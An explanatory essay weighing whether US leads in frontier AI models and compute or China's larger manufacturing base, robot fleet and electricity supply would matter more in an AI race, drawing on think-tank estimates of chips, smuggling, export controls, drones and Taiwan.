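# AI capability or manufacturing scale: which matters more in an AI race?

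## What is being compared, and where do the United States and China stand?

The United States and China lead in different parts of what an automated economy would need. American companies build the most capable AI models and design the chips that dominate the market for training and running them. China has a larger manufacturing industry and about five times as many factory robots, and it generates about twice as much electricity. Analysts disagree about which country's advantages are more important. The answer would matter a great deal if AI became able to do most human work, from scientific research to running a production line, but there is no need to settle it while AI mostly writes text and code.

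One view holds that the country with the best AI and the most computing power would win. Its AI could do research and engineering faster than any human workforce, and some of that research would improve the AI itself, so an early lead would grow. The leader would also be best able to engineer solutions to shortages elsewhere in its economy. The other view holds that even excellent designs for robots, chips, power plants and weapons have to be built from physical materials on machines that already exist, and China has more of those machines.

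Both positions appear in policy writing, usually in milder forms. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank focused on technology competition, judges with high confidence that China leads in advanced manufacturing. But SCSP's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) suggests that American generative AI and new software-driven production methods could offset that lead if American industry adopts them widely. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a lead in chips is not enough, because AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input and chips are of little use without energy, data and talent. That argument covers only what it takes to build AI, while the case for manufacturing also covers what AI would need to change anything outside a data centre.

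### Terms

Frontier AI capability means what the most advanced AI models can do at a given time, including models that their makers have not released. Comparing only products on general sale can miss part of a country's lead, because companies hold some models back. According to *AI's Economic Winners*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the American company Anthropic was concerned about cyberattacks when it announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and gave a preview to a group of organisations so that they could test and improve defences.

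Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Manufacturing scale is how much a country can physically produce, given its factories, machines, energy, suppliers and workers. Statistics record what factories did produce, so they can understate what a country could produce in an emergency, when a plant running at half capacity could raise its output or a car factory could switch to making drones. The two terms overlap because chips are made in factories and data centres need power stations, so a country's lead in compute depends on manufacturing, either its own or another country's.

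Much of the dispute is about two feedback loops. In an intelligence explosion, AI models do the work of AI researchers and produce better models, which do that work faster, so AI's cognitive abilities grow at an increasing pace. Copying software costs almost nothing, and the loop could in principle run for some time in existing data centres. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Each round starts with more machines than the last, but it also has to wait for ore, steel, concrete and electricity. The United States looks better placed to start the intelligence explosion, while China starts with more of what an industrial explosion would need. It is unclear whether the country with the better AI could get its own industrial growth going before its rival caught up in AI.

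### What winning could mean

People who argue about who would win an AI race often mean different things by "winning." It can mean greater economic size, military superiority or, much harder to achieve, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

The United States has the world's largest economy by GDP, but its manufacturing sector is much smaller than China's. Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*, which draws on United Nations statistics, puts manufacturing at just over 10 percent of the American economy in 2023 and 27 percent of the Chinese one. Leading in AI development also doesn't guarantee the largest economic gain from it. CFR stresses that deployment is fairly independent of development, and cites a Microsoft estimate that ranked the United States twenty-fourth by the share of people who used generative AI in the second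 half of 2025.

Military superiority depends more on timing. Each side starts with the equipment it already has, and if the war goes on, the outcome also depends on how fast each side replaces its losses. A country with better AI might win a short war through better planning, cyberattacks or a few superior weapons, but lose a long one to an opponent with more factories.

A decisive strategic advantage is harder to achieve than either. The United States has the largest economy today but cannot dominate China, because China has nuclear weapons. Yet such an advantage might not require the largest economy. A country that found a way to disable its rivals' weapons would not have to outproduce them, even if their industry had been on course to overtake its own ten years later. One can therefore consistently expect the AI leader to gain dominance if any country does, and the manufacturing leader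 to have the larger economy if none does.

### The figures

Manufacturing is usually measured by value added, which is the value of what producers make minus the goods and services they use up in making it (definition reproduced in Our World in Data, 2026). *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?* ("How much is global manufacturing worth?"), by the freight-software company Cargoson, compiles national totals for 2024. China accounts for 27.7 percent of the world total ($4,661 billion) and the United States for 17.3 percent ($2,913 billion), so Chinese manufacturing is 1.6 times the size of American manufacturing. In 2005 the United States was ahead of China, with 21.8 percent to China's 9.5 percent.

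Other sources give similar figures. World Bank data in *China: Manufacturing value added* show the same Chinese total for 2024. *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts China's share at 28 percent for 2023, and Voronoi puts it at 29 percent for the same year. China's industry ministry puts the country's share of global industrial output at about 30 percent, according to China Daily (2025).

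The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association, is the standard source for data on robots. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and American factories installed almost 38,500, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) reports that China had 2,027,200 robots in use in 2024 and the United States had 393,700.

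The American advantages are harder to measure. Analysts estimate each country's share of compute largely from chip sales and known data centres. They usually measure the software lead (how far one country's best AI models are ahead of another's) by how many months a rival takes to match a given test result. Electricity use is a rough check on the compute estimates. ARI estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, against 140 in China. Those totals include a lot of non-AI computing, and a country with more efficient chips gets more AI work out of each unit of power.

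| Measure | China | United States | Comparison | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, value added | 27.7% | 17.3% | China 1.6 times | 2024 | Cargoson |
| Share of world manufacturing, gross output | nearly 35% | about 12% | China about 3 times | published 2025 | SCSP |
| Industrial robots installed in the year | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | China about 9 times | 2025 | IFR |
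| Industrial robots in use | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | China about 5 times | 2024 | IFR |
| Electricity generation | about double | – | China about 2 times | published 2026 | CFR |
| Compute (data-centre electricity as a rough guide) | 140 TWh | 184–231 TWh | US ahead | 2024 | ARI |
| Frontier models | second | first | US ahead | published 2026 | CFR |

China's lead over the United States in factory robots is growing, because its share of new installations is larger than its share of existing robots. In 2025, Chinese factories installed about 90% as many robots as American factories had in use in 2024. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that China's stock doubled from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024.

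### What the table leaves out

Value added is a poor guide to physical volume. A dollar of it may come from a patented medicine or a ship's hull, and only the hull is much evidence of a country's ability to build robots. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a CSIS study by Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. The same arm therefore adds less to a Chinese total in dollars than to an American one. Exchange rates and falling prices also distort the trend. In the World Bank series, Chinese value added peaked at $4,909 billion in 2021 and was about 5 percent lower in 2024, although the country's robot stock doubled over those years.

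China leads by about three to one in gross output, the full value of what factories produce, but this measure overstates its lead. Suppose one plant makes parts and sells them for $70 to a second plant, which assembles them into a product worth $100. Gross output is $170, although customers end up with only $100 worth of goods. Value added counts the parts only once. A country that makes many of its own components, as China does, looks larger in gross output simply because of this double counting. The ratio of 1.6 is the better default because it has a clear date and no double counting, and 3 is a high estimate. Electricity gives a ratio of about 2. A kilowatt-hour is the same in both countries, but homes and offices use much of the electricity.

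The choice of ratio affects how long the United States would take to catch up. Suppose automated industry doubled every 12 months in the United States and every 18 months in China. American industry would draw level after about two years if China started 1.6 times as large, and after nearly five if China started three times as large.

Robot counts have a different weakness because they treat all machines as equal. The definition in IFR's *New World Robotics Data* (2026) covers any automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes of movement, so a simple arm that shifts boxes and a precise welding machine both count as one. Grant-Chapman and colleagues point out that most such robots do a very narrow range of tasks at high speed. Even so, at a Chang'an car factory in Chongqing, more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help to turn out a car every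 minute. An industrial explosion would need machines that can also build and repair other machines and cope with unfamiliar work. The obvious candidates are humanoid robots, but companies sold only an estimated 16,000 of those in 2025, most of them Chinese. In many of the uses their makers advertise, a person still controls the robot remotely. The CSIS researchers add that Chinese firms have reasons to exaggerate, since robot purchases attract subsidies and start-ups want to show large orders.

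American factories are more automated per worker than Chinese ones. They had 323 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025, compared with 193 in China, according to IFR statistics in Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) ("Only four countries have more robotised industry than Sweden"). South Korea had the most, at 1,066. These figures depend on estimates of each country's workforce. Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* put China at 470 robots per 10,000 workers, ahead of Germany and Japan. IFR then adopted updated figures for the Chinese workforce, and its density for 2024 came out at 166. At that density, 2 million robots imply about 122 million manufacturing workers. China therefore leads in total robots mostly because its industry is so large, and much of that industry still relies on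 human labour.

Manufacturing scale does not measure quality. By 2022, only 4 percent of Chinese manufacturers had reached leading-edge levels of digital and intelligent production, according to Chinese state-affiliated sources cited by SCSP. *China becomes the world's fourth manufacturing power* (Li, 2025) reports on an index from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, an official body, that measures manufacturing development rather than volume. The United States scored 191 points for 2024, while Germany, China and Japan each scored between 120 and 140.

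Counting allies, the United States, the European Union and Japan together account for 38.6 percent of world manufacturing value added, 1.4 times China's share, according to Cargoson's figures. But China installed 59 percent of all new industrial robots in 2025, so no coalition of other countries could have matched it that year. China still has less than half of the robots already in use, at most about 2.4 million of the world's 5 million, assuming it retired none in 2025.

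Whether to count allied factories depends on the kind of race. In a long economic contest with open trade, American firms can buy Japanese and German machines, as they do now. Most robot hardware in the United States comes from Japan and Europe, according to IFR. In a war or sudden crisis, allies might keep their machines or be unable to ship them. Chinese manufacturers, by comparison, supplied 55 percent of their home robot market in 2025. Allied production also depends partly on Chinese inputs. As of 2023, China processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths, which ARI describes as critical for advanced electric motors and for the magnets in data-centre cooling.

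## Why might a lead in compute and models decide the race?

A lead in compute might decide the race because it helps a country build better models, which it can then use on industrial and military problems. A country's stock of AI chips limits how many copies of a model, and so how many AI workers, it can run at once. The same chips run the experiments that show which new training methods work. A country with more compute can put more AI workers on AI research and test more of their ideas, so its models improve faster.

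In *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) expects the advantages of compute in training, deployment and experiments to reinforce one another, which would make it increasingly hard for other countries to catch up. One objection is that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, which helps followers reach any fixed level. But the leader can apply the same efficiency gains to a larger stock of chips, and pushing the frontier forward still takes exponentially more compute.

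Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications, and expects applications to include manufacturing and weapons in future. The evidence gets weaker at each stage. Analysts can roughly count chips, but they have to model how much faster research would go with more compute, and what better models would do for factories and armies is still mostly conjecture.

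### "Why America Wins"

*Why America Wins* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes the fullest case that a lead in compute and models will decide the race. Many readers had objected that the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, underrated China. The group replied that the outcome depends on compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if China kept smuggling chips and made more of its own.

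In the scenario, the US has five times as much compute as China, but China stays only three to six months behind through 2028. Progress depends on how much compute a single project can use, and each American company has only part of the national total. Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had impressed Western observers, had barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and brings two-thirds of them, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, which is only one and a half to two times as much. The gap also stays small because methods leak between companies and countries.

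Some critics thought Chinese talent could make up the difference, since China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The group answered that American companies recruit from the whole world, and that extra researchers achieve less than one might expect because they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. It had modelled an extreme case in which AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger, each AI worker is as productive as the best human researchers, and compute stays fixed. Progress became only 25 times faster, so the group argued that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would have very little effect.

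That conclusion holds only once AI does most of the research. If research speed always rose with talent at the rate the 25-fold estimate implies (talent to the power of about 0.47), four times as many good researchers would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. This is a rough extrapolation from one modelled case, but it suggests that human talent could matter a good deal until AI workers greatly outnumber humans. After that, compute determines the size of the workforce.

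The estimate also implies a limit on what the United States could gain from having more AI workers, because research speed rises much more slowly than their number. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought considers a smaller gap. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models were equally capable. The American lab would then do in a year what takes the Chinese one almost 23 months.

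Small leads would matter more if AI made research much faster. If one project reached a 25-fold speedup three months before its rival, it would make progress in those months that would have taken about six years at the earlier pace.

### What the 2026 figures change

Newer estimates put China further behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses customs records to follow where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including China's domestically made chips. The American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US holds over 70 percent of global AI compute, widening the gap with China").

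| Source | United States | China | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 15% | 5 | Advanced AI chips, 2024 |
| Epoch AI | 72% | about 10% | about 7 | AI compute added since 2022, published October 2026 |

The American share is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate, while China's is a third lower and the rest of the world's is higher. Different methods may explain part of the difference, but the American share of the newest chips suggests that the gap is still growing. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

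A Chinese estimate shows a much smaller gap. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share at 21 percent and the United States' at 46 percent. Wu expects China's share to reach 30 percent by 2030. These figures cover computing capacity in general, so they are a weaker measure of the ability to train and run frontier models.

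### Virtual employees

Compute could also matter if Chinese models were as good as American ones. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this would not be decisive. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. Similarly, China can put enough chips into one training run to produce a competitive model, but it has fewer left to run that model for companies and researchers.

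Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees" who do the work of remote colleagues. How many a country can employ depends on its compute. They could work in fields such as drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research, and the resulting growth would add to national power over time. Heim puts the American advantage in compute at roughly ten times, but in the accompanying chart the United States has 77 percent and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six.

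Chinese models did not catch up with American ones, despite predictions that they would. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs were six to nine months ahead and had roughly seven times as much compute. The virtual-employees argument does not depend on that lead in models, though the lead would make each American AI worker more useful.

Parrack starts from nine units of American compute for every Chinese unit. If China put half of its unit into research, an American lab could match that effort with half a unit, leaving the United States with 8.5 units for other work and China with 0.5. The United States could then run 17 times as many AI workers outside research. Parrack suggests that it could assign several AI defenders to each Chinese AI attacker and still have more workers everywhere else.

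These ratios are less exact than they look. American data centres also serve customers abroad, so some of their AI workers add to other countries' output. The ratios also measure raw processing power, but memory speed, or how fast a chip reads from memory, often limits how fast it can run a model. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares the best chips from Huawei and Nvidia, the leading Chinese and American designers. At the prices it assumes, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar, but the two may be equal in memory speed per dollar. China's disadvantage in running AI workers may therefore be smaller than its share of compute suggests. Its larger problem is that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

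### Could China pool its chips?

The AI Futures Project meant its assumption about pooling to be generous to China. Using Epoch's newer shares, two-thirds of China's compute would be less than 7 percent of the world total, and an American project with 15 to 20 percent would have two to three times as much.

China's large sites are small by American standards. *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. In the summer of 2026, China opened its first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips, in Zhengzhou. According to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), the cluster could meet 5 to 10 percent of Chinese demand for running AI models if it were used for nothing else.

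Pooling chips is also a technical problem, because a government order could quickly bring them under one owner but would not make them work well together. In 2025 Epoch AI judged China's domestic chip supply insufficient for training frontier models, because many developers shared it and the chips often had defects. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

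American compute has meanwhile become more concentrated. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent some of it to other firms, so these figures do not show how much any one AI project can use. But the trend fits the AI Futures Project's expectation that companies would concentrate compute.

### Export controls and smuggling

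The American lead in compute depends partly on policy. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's best chips with equipment from the United States and its allies, and American rules have barred it from selling advanced chips to China since 2022. The AI Futures Project estimates that these controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, and a strong lead until 2035 or later if enforcement is strict.

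A change in export rules could have a similar effect. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, studied the possible sale of Nvidia's B30A chip to China. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, Nvidia's best chips. Chinese labs could then have had supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost.

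Export controls have also failed. TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, according to RAND. Together, these dies provide as much compute as about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Heim thought smuggling mattered much less, because even the highest estimates typically involved tens of thousands of chips.

Later estimates are far higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined evidence from indictments with reports on China's black market. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute but only 3 percent of the world's. Trade records also suggest continued evasion. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*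 found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

Even the top of Epoch's range would leave China far behind. Epoch's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production had given China the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Adding 1.6 million, the top of the range, would bring the total to 2.8 million, or about 13 percent of the world's stock. American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres, and these estimates exclude that compute. Smuggling and renting could still matter a great deal to a single Chinese project, which needs to match only the leading American project,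 not the whole country.

### How soon could China make its own chips?

The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforced the controls strictly and extended them to key equipment and components. The main obstacle is extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very fine circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has built the machines.

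Epoch AI's 2026 forecast is at least as pessimistic about China's prospects this decade. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's when measured in compute. Much of that output also depends on foreign components. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly, and Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

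Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei in 2026, and that this gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

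Epoch also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That is 14 to 20 times its expected output in 2026, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Other Chinese companies design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Unless China imports or smuggles many more chips, its share of the world's compute will probably fall before it rises.

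### Electricity

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's power buildout could help it narrow the gap in AI. The AI Futures Project accepts that China has a big advantage in energy but does not expect energy to be a big obstacle for the United States in 2027 and 2028. Data centres need only enough power to run the chips they have, and the group thinks the United States can find enough for its chips.

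Events in 2026 partly support this view. CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, because new chip factories take years to build. Spare electricity does little for a country that cannot get enough chips. China must also use some of its extra power to make up for weaker chips. RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 leading Nvidia chips might take 300,000 Huawei chips and more energy.

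Power can still run short in particular places even while chips are scarce. Egan warned in 2025 that permitting rules and other regulations could keep the United States from meeting large data centres' demand for power. The risk would grow if chip production caught up with demand. The United States receives more than 70 percent of new AI compute, so it has to find most of the extra power. China could connect new chips to power more easily if it had them.

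### If the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s

The AI Futures Project concedes that its argument depends on timing. It expects the crucial period of the intelligence explosion to fall in 2027 and 2028, when China will still lack chips and the United States will still have enough electricity. The group agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead, because China could be making its own advanced chips by then and would have more electricity to run them.

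For the early 2030s, Epoch's forecast weakens the first of these reasons. Even in the optimistic case, Huawei would start the decade making less than a fifth as much compute per year as Nvidia. China's advantage in electricity could matter sooner, but only if China could get enough chips to use the power. The longer-term outlook depends partly on LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking layers of circuits to make up for less advanced printing. Huawei plans to first use it in an AI chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips of its own.

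## Why might factories decide the race instead?

AI can do little in the physical world without machines, so the country that builds the most machines might win even with weaker models. This case rests on four claims. First, wars use up weapons, so the side that replaces them faster gains over time. Second, robots improve with practice, so the country with the most robots would end up with the best ones. Third, data centres and power stations are construction projects, and China builds on a larger scale. Fourth, chips are manufactured goods, so the American lead in compute depends on factories, many of them in Taiwan. A reader can accept some of these claims without the others, and not all of them favour China.

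### Wars use up weapons

Ukraine shows how many weapons a modern war can consume. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day, and aimed for 20 million a year, as Struck-Feshchenko reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Most are small. The 8–9 million drones in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* ("Ukraine produced 8–9 million FPV drones this year") are all first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Long-range drones are much scarcer. Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

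RBC-Ukraine credits the number of small drones with changing how Russia attacks. Russian troops used to advance in groups of 30 to 50, which are easy targets for an army with plenty of drones. Enough cheap weapons can therefore make a way of fighting unworkable. They have not been enough to win the war, since Ukraine was still fighting in late 2026 after making millions of drones. The production figures also come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to look strong, and they don't show how many targets the drones hit.

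These numbers are better evidence that volume matters than that China would win on volume. Ukraine assembles millions of simple drones with a far smaller industry than the United States has, so a country does not need China's factories to do it. Parts could be a bigger problem. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, traces the success of the Chinese drone maker DJI to the dense network of component suppliers in Shenzhen, which let DJI try out designs quickly and cut its costs to levels that foreign rivals could not match. Drone motors also need strong magnets, which depend on the heavy rare earths that China refines.

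Larger weapons depend on heavier industry. *Powering Prosperity*, by the American energy-security group SAFE, names five sectors as key to defence readiness: chipmaking, aluminium smelting, car manufacturing, steelmaking and oil refining. The United States lags China in four of them.

Better AI could make up for some of this. The damage single-use drones do is roughly their number times their chance of hitting a target. If China launched three times as many drones, American drones that hit three times as often would do as much damage. New guidance software could also improve a whole stockpile at once, if the drones had the sensors and processors to run it.

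Numbers count for more when weapons survive to fight again. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side outnumbered three to one would need weapons nine times as effective to match its opponent. If it were outnumbered 1.6 to one, the ratio of Chinese to American manufacturing value added, it would need weapons about 2.6 times as effective. The model ignores surprise, terrain and supply, but it shows why better technology can offset a moderate shortage of weapons much more easily than a severe one.

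### More robots, more data, better robots

In *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, Casado and Neuberger (2025) argue that China's lead in robots could soon become almost impossible to overcome. Language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet, but there is no comparable record of how to thread a cable through a chassis or do the laundry. Robots could create one as they work. A country with more robots would collect more data and train better control software, which would give companies a reason to buy more robots. Casado and Neuberger add that Chinese factories are already full of cameras and sensors connected by 5G networks.

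Both write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and could profit from the lighter regulation of robotics that they call for. The loop is still plausible, but they support it with an analogy to language models and cite no experiment in which data from working robots improved a robot model. Rhodium Group does not test the loop either. It describes the loop only in a scenario for 2035 in which American strategy fails, and it stresses that its scenarios are not predictions.

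The value of the data depends on what the robots do. A welding arm that repeats one movement a million times produces data about only that movement. Most of China's 2 million factory robots do narrow, repetitive work, so their data is much less varied than one might expect from their number. An American company with a few thousand robots in many different workplaces could have more useful data than a Chinese one with a hundred thousand identical arms. Companies would also have to record and share their data, and they might prefer to keep it from competitors.

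Each additional batch of data also tends to help less than the last. Suppose that every tenfold increase in useful data halved a robot's failure rate. A country with five times as much data as its rival would then have a failure rate about 38 percent lower. Whether that started a loop would depend on how many more robots companies bought as a result. If price or safety rules kept companies from buying more, better control software would add few robots and little new data.

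Humanoid robots could gather more varied data, although many cannot yet do skilled work unless a person controls them remotely. Remote control could even help start the loop, because the robot can record what its cameras see along with the movements a skilled operator chooses in response.

China's advantage in robot hardware is better documented. Chinese companies make up about 63 percent of the supply chain for humanoid robots, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate that Rhodium Group cites. Morgan Stanley also calculated that replacing every Chinese part in the second generation of Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. At those costs, a company that used Chinese parts could build almost three times as many robots as one that spent the same amount but avoided them.

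Some precision parts have been an exception, including harmonic reducers. These are gears in a robot's joints that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, and they must be made to within thousandths of a millimetre. Casado and Neuberger report that Japan's Sumitomo and the German-Japanese company Harmonic Drive have together held 95 percent of the world market. But a Chinese company, Green Harmonic, now sells comparable parts for 30 to 50 percent less and has more than 30 percent of the Chinese market. Since China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, the 95 percent figure probably describes an earlier period. Rhodium reports similar progress but takes the claim about quality from a16z, so the two reports count as one source for that claim.

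Both sources also overstate how automated China is. Casado and Neuberger wrote that China would soon pass South Korea and Singapore in robots relative to population, and Rhodium ranks China close to first. South Korea is still far ahead in the robot federation's revised figures.

### Power stations and data centres

China can build power stations quickly, an advantage it cannot yet use in full. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the capacity it projects for the United States. But Huawei's leading system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power. If that ratio holds, China's electricity could support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia hardware. Rhodium still considers this ample to match total American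 compute in 2030, if China can get enough chips.

In the United States, getting power to the site often delays data centres. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* warns that how fast large data centres can connect to the grid is a new constraint on computing. Rhodium expects equipment backlogs, permits and queues for grid connections to limit new supply through 2030. It is more hopeful about the 2030s, when investment in advanced nuclear and geothermal power could produce results and Japanese and Korean factories could supply more grid equipment.

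Companies have planned or begun about $2 trillion worth of data-centre projects in the United States, and up to three-quarters of the cost is for equipment such as chips and servers, according to Oxford Economics research reported by Jiang (2026). China profits from this boom through Asian supply chains. Its exports of computing components have risen sharply, although DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, points out that part of the increase comes from higher prices.

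China could also use its place in these supply chains to slow American construction. Optical fibres need germanium, and a rack of AI chips can require dozens of times as much fibre-optic cable as an ordinary server rack. China controls about 79 percent of germanium production and restricted exports in 2023 in response to American chip controls. Rhodium Group argues that data-centre companies could guarantee enough demand to expand production in the United States, Canada and Belgium. Replacing Chinese rare earths would take longer, since new mines outside China need about eight years on average. The United States could also slow its own construction by cutting China out of its grid too quickly. Carnegie Mellon University researchers warn that a blanket ban on Chinese components would restrict the building that the country needs to compete.

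So far, though, these obstacles have not stopped the United States from building far more AI infrastructure than China. American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

### Chips and Taiwan

The lead in compute is itself a manufacturing lead, but most of the factories are not American. The United States has only 10 percent of the world's chip fabrication capacity, according to SAFE. Oxford Economics (2026) finds that almost all chips below 10 nanometres, which advanced AI needs, are made in Asia, including Taiwan, South Korea and mainland China. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about 85 percent of it.

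This dependence worried American officials long before the AI race. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 1987 that reliance on foreign microelectronics put the country's precision weapons at risk. A blockade of Taiwan would now also threaten the supply of new AI chips. Rhodium Group believes there is an elevated risk of serious Chinese pressure on Taiwan, short of open war, during Donald Trump's presidency, and is watching for signs that China could gain more control over Taiwan's chip exports.

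Some production has moved to Arizona, where TSMC's first factory began commercial production in late 2024 with defect rates similar to those of comparable factories in Taiwan, according to Monexus (2026). TSMC has brought forward the start of more advanced production at its second factory there from 2028 to the second half of 2027. But Rhodium reports that TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their capacity to a newer generation, so Arizona will still be behind Taiwan.

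If Taiwanese exports stopped, American data centres would keep the chips they already had. An intelligence explosion that began soon afterwards might therefore run on existing hardware, while a slower contest would depend on how quickly other factories could replace the lost supply. China would not automatically gain what the United States lost. Advanced chip factories need foreign equipment, spare parts and maintenance, and Rhodium warns that the tools in China's factories could fail over time without them. Foreign toolmakers also depend on China, because chipmaking tools contain magnets made with Chinese rare earths.

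*Voltcraft: Industrial Competition in the Age of AI*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats compute as an industrial product. Ryan Fedasiuk, who worked on the report, explained its argument in an interview with Faster, Please!, a newsletter and podcast. Like Heim, Fedasiuk thinks good models are not enough without the chips to run them at scale, so he expects the race to depend on who can build compute and install it around the world.

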